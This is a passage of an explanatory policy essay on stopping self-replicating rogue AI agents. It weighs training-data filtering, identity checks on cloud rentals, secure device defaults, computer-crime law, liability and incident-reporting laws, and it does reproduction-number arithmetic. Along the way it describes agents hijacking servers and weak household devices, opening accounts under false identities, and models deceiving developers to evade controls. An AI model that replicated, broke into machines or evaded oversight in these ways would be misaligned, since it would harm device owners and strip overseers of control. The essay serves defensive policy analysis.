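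For an agent that carries its own weights, the Chinese companies' decisions matter more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because the Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen ran the whole chain from Canada to India. A stricter threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI would mainly affect text-only agents, and those companies can already close a releaser's account. A company that publishes weights has to decide before it publishes them, because it can't take them back.

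### Removing dangerous skills before publication

A developer can try to make an open-weight model less useful to someone who wants to release a rogue agent by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. But if removing material about cyberattacks lowered a new model's score on a hacking test from 90 to 81 percent, and the developer's previous model had scored 30 percent, the new model would still score far higher than the previous one.

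The filtering would then cancel only 15 percent of the improvement between the two models. If an agent's chance of breaking into each machine fell in the same proportion as the score, each copy would make 10 percent fewer new copies. A reproduction number of 2 would fall to about 1.8, so the agent would still spread, but more slowly. A test score is only a rough guide to success against real machines, and filtering might make a bigger difference on harder ones.

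In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering against a different danger, biological weapons, by removing related material from the training data of small models. The filtered models withstood a lot of further training meant to restore the knowledge, much more than models with ordinary safeguards did. But they could still use the information if someone included it in their instructions.

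An agent with internet access could exploit that weakness, as the Toronto worm did when it looked up newly published flaws. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming, so a developer can't remove everything that would help an attacker without making the model worse at programming.

The overlap is even greater for copying. In the Palisade tests, most models were better at breaking in than at moving the weights and starting the new model. Those last two steps are routine server administration, and customers want models that do them well. As models improve at this work, they will probably also get better at replicating, even if developers remove every hacking manual.

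Filtering is still worth doing, since it is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model after publication. But it protects people only if every leading developer does it, because someone who wants to release a rogue agent can choose whichever open-weight model has the fewest restrictions.

### Identity checks on computing power

Most people releasing an agent could honestly pass an identity check when they rented the first machine. But the check would leave a record of who they were, which might deter those who care about getting caught. It could also block later copies of the agent that had to open their own accounts.

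In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. The rule's main purpose was to stop foreign adversaries from misusing American computing power, so it wouldn't have required the same checks on an American releaser. It would also have made companies report foreign customers who trained very large models, which takes much more computing power than running an agent on one or two GPUs.

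A rule like this needs to cover nearly every company that rents out suitable machines. Suppose there are 50 such companies, and each has a 95 percent chance of rejecting an agent's false identity, independently of the others. The chance that all of them reject it is only

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8 percent

The agent would therefore have a 92 percent chance of getting at least one account. Companies could greatly reduce that chance by sharing information about rejected applications, so that a false identity rejected by one company would be rejected by all of them. Stricter checks would also reduce privacy and convenience somewhat for honest customers, and people without standard documents might lose access.

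Cloud companies could save their strictest checks for GPU rentals and for customers who open many accounts. That would do little to stop text-only agents, which can run on the cheapest servers. A check by the model provider would be more useful against those agents.

Even a perfect system wouldn't cover computers that the releaser already owns. Air and colleagues point out that both of the newer Qwen models they tested are small enough to run on high-end consumer graphics cards. A person could start the first copy at home, and if the agent spread by hijacking machines, it would never need to open an account.

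### Safer household devices

Secure default settings would protect devices whose owners never change them. Since 2020, California has required makers of connected devices to give each device its own password or make the user set a new one. Britain banned easily guessed default passwords in April 2024 and made manufacturers state how long they will provide security updates. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require products to be secure by default and generally to receive security updates for at least five years.

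A password rule alone would leave some of the easiest targets unprotected. The imitation Android devices in Anthropic's replication test had no password on the connection the worm used. The European law probably covers such weaknesses better, because it also requires manufacturers to limit the ways into a device.

New rules work slowly because old devices stay in use. If people replaced a fifth of their TV boxes every year, and every new box were secure, it would take about three years to replace half of the vulnerable ones, which is just enough to stop an agent with a reproduction number of 2. If the reproduction number were 5, it would take about seven years. Enforcement could take even longer, since many of the worst boxes come from little-known brands that sell through online marketplaces. Governments could speed up enforcement by making the marketplaces responsible for what they sell.

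### Which laws already apply to a releaser?

Telling an agent to break into other people's computers is a crime in most countries. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who knowingly sends out a program and intentionally damages computers with it. A first offence can carry up to ten years in prison, or life if the person knowingly or recklessly causes a death. The Act also covers people who intentionally enter a computer without permission and cause damage they didn't intend, so someone who released an agent couldn't escape conviction by claiming, as Morris did, that the program got out of hand.

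The law is less clear if the releaser never mentioned hacking. Suppose someone tells an agent to earn money and make copies of itself, and the agent hijacks servers to do it. Prosecutors would have to show that the person intended the break-ins, perhaps by pointing to the tools that person gave the agent or the warnings they ignored. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers reckless damage, but only if the offender knew the act was unauthorised. Courts have had few chances to decide how these rules apply when an agent breaks into computers without being told to.

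An agent that pays for its computers and earns its money honestly may not break any of these laws. Conway Research could therefore advertise its self-replicating automatons openly. To prevent such launches, a government would need a new rule, such as requiring every agent that can rent servers to have a named person who is responsible for it and can switch it off. Such a rule would also give hosting companies a clear reason to remove agents without such a person.

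### Who pays for the damage?

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it or send it to prison. Victims could sue the releaser, who would remain responsible even after abandoning the copies. But the releaser may be impossible to find, and few individuals could pay for even a small part of the damage from a large outbreak.

Victims might then sue the developer that published the model's weights. The developer could argue that the releaser's crime caused the damage. In the United States, this defence is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and the replication tests make it harder to argue that it wasn't. Model licences often disclaim liability, but they generally don't bind victims who never agreed to them. A court would still have to decide whether publishing the weights was careless, given how many people use them for harmless work.

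In Europe, a new product liability law covers software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for some kinds of damage without proving that the maker was careless, but they must show that the product was defective. The law exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It isn't yet clear how courts will treat a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

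Greater liability would give developers a reason to test for replication and filter their training data. It could also discourage them from publishing useful models, and it would have little effect on developers in countries where victims can't enforce a judgment.

### What must companies report when control is lost?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and greatly increases the risk of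 a catastrophe.

The threshold is much higher for purely financial damage. The law generally treats harm as catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a self-replicating agent stole $10 million and injured nobody, the incident might therefore not require a report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A deadline of 72 hours rather than 15 days could make a big difference. If an agent's copies doubled every three days, there would be twice as many after 72 hours and 32 times as many after 15 days.

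However, both laws regulate developers, not the people who release agents. A developer may not know that somebody has launched an agent on a model it published months ago. But California also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim or a security company could report one.

Small models may also fall outside the law. SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A common estimate of the number of operations is

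6 × parameters × training tokens

Liu and colleagues report that another Alibaba model, Qwen3-max, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade's three-hop chain, was trained on the same number, its training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold. Lawmakers set the threshold high because they were mostly worried about the largest models and wanted to avoid burdening small developers.

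### Which measures would deter a releaser?

Laws and identity checks deter people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. That describes many of the hobbyists and founders behind the experiments of 2023 to 2026, some of whom used their own names. A clear rule that people are responsible for break-ins by agents they launch might persuade them to add a reliable off switch or not to launch the agent. This could prevent a large share of careless releases with few downsides.

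Professional criminals already accept some risk of prison, so another law would probably change little for them. They are more likely to care about payment records that could lead the police to them. A state that releases an agent has little to fear from its own courts, though it may worry about retaliation. Someone who wants to cause mass harm, or who believes AI has a right to be free, may accept punishment or even welcome the attention.

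For those people, refusals, filtering and safer devices can only slow the release or limit how far the copies spread. But several modest obstacles can stop an outbreak when they work together. Suppose an agent would have a reproduction number of 3 without them. Filtering reduces its success rate by 10 percent, better default settings protect half of its targets, and faster clean-up shortens each copy's life by 30 percent. If these effects are independent, the reproduction number becomes

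3 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.95

and the number of copies tends to shrink. None of the three measures would have been enough by itself. The margin is small, though, and a releaser who fails can try again with a better model a few months later.
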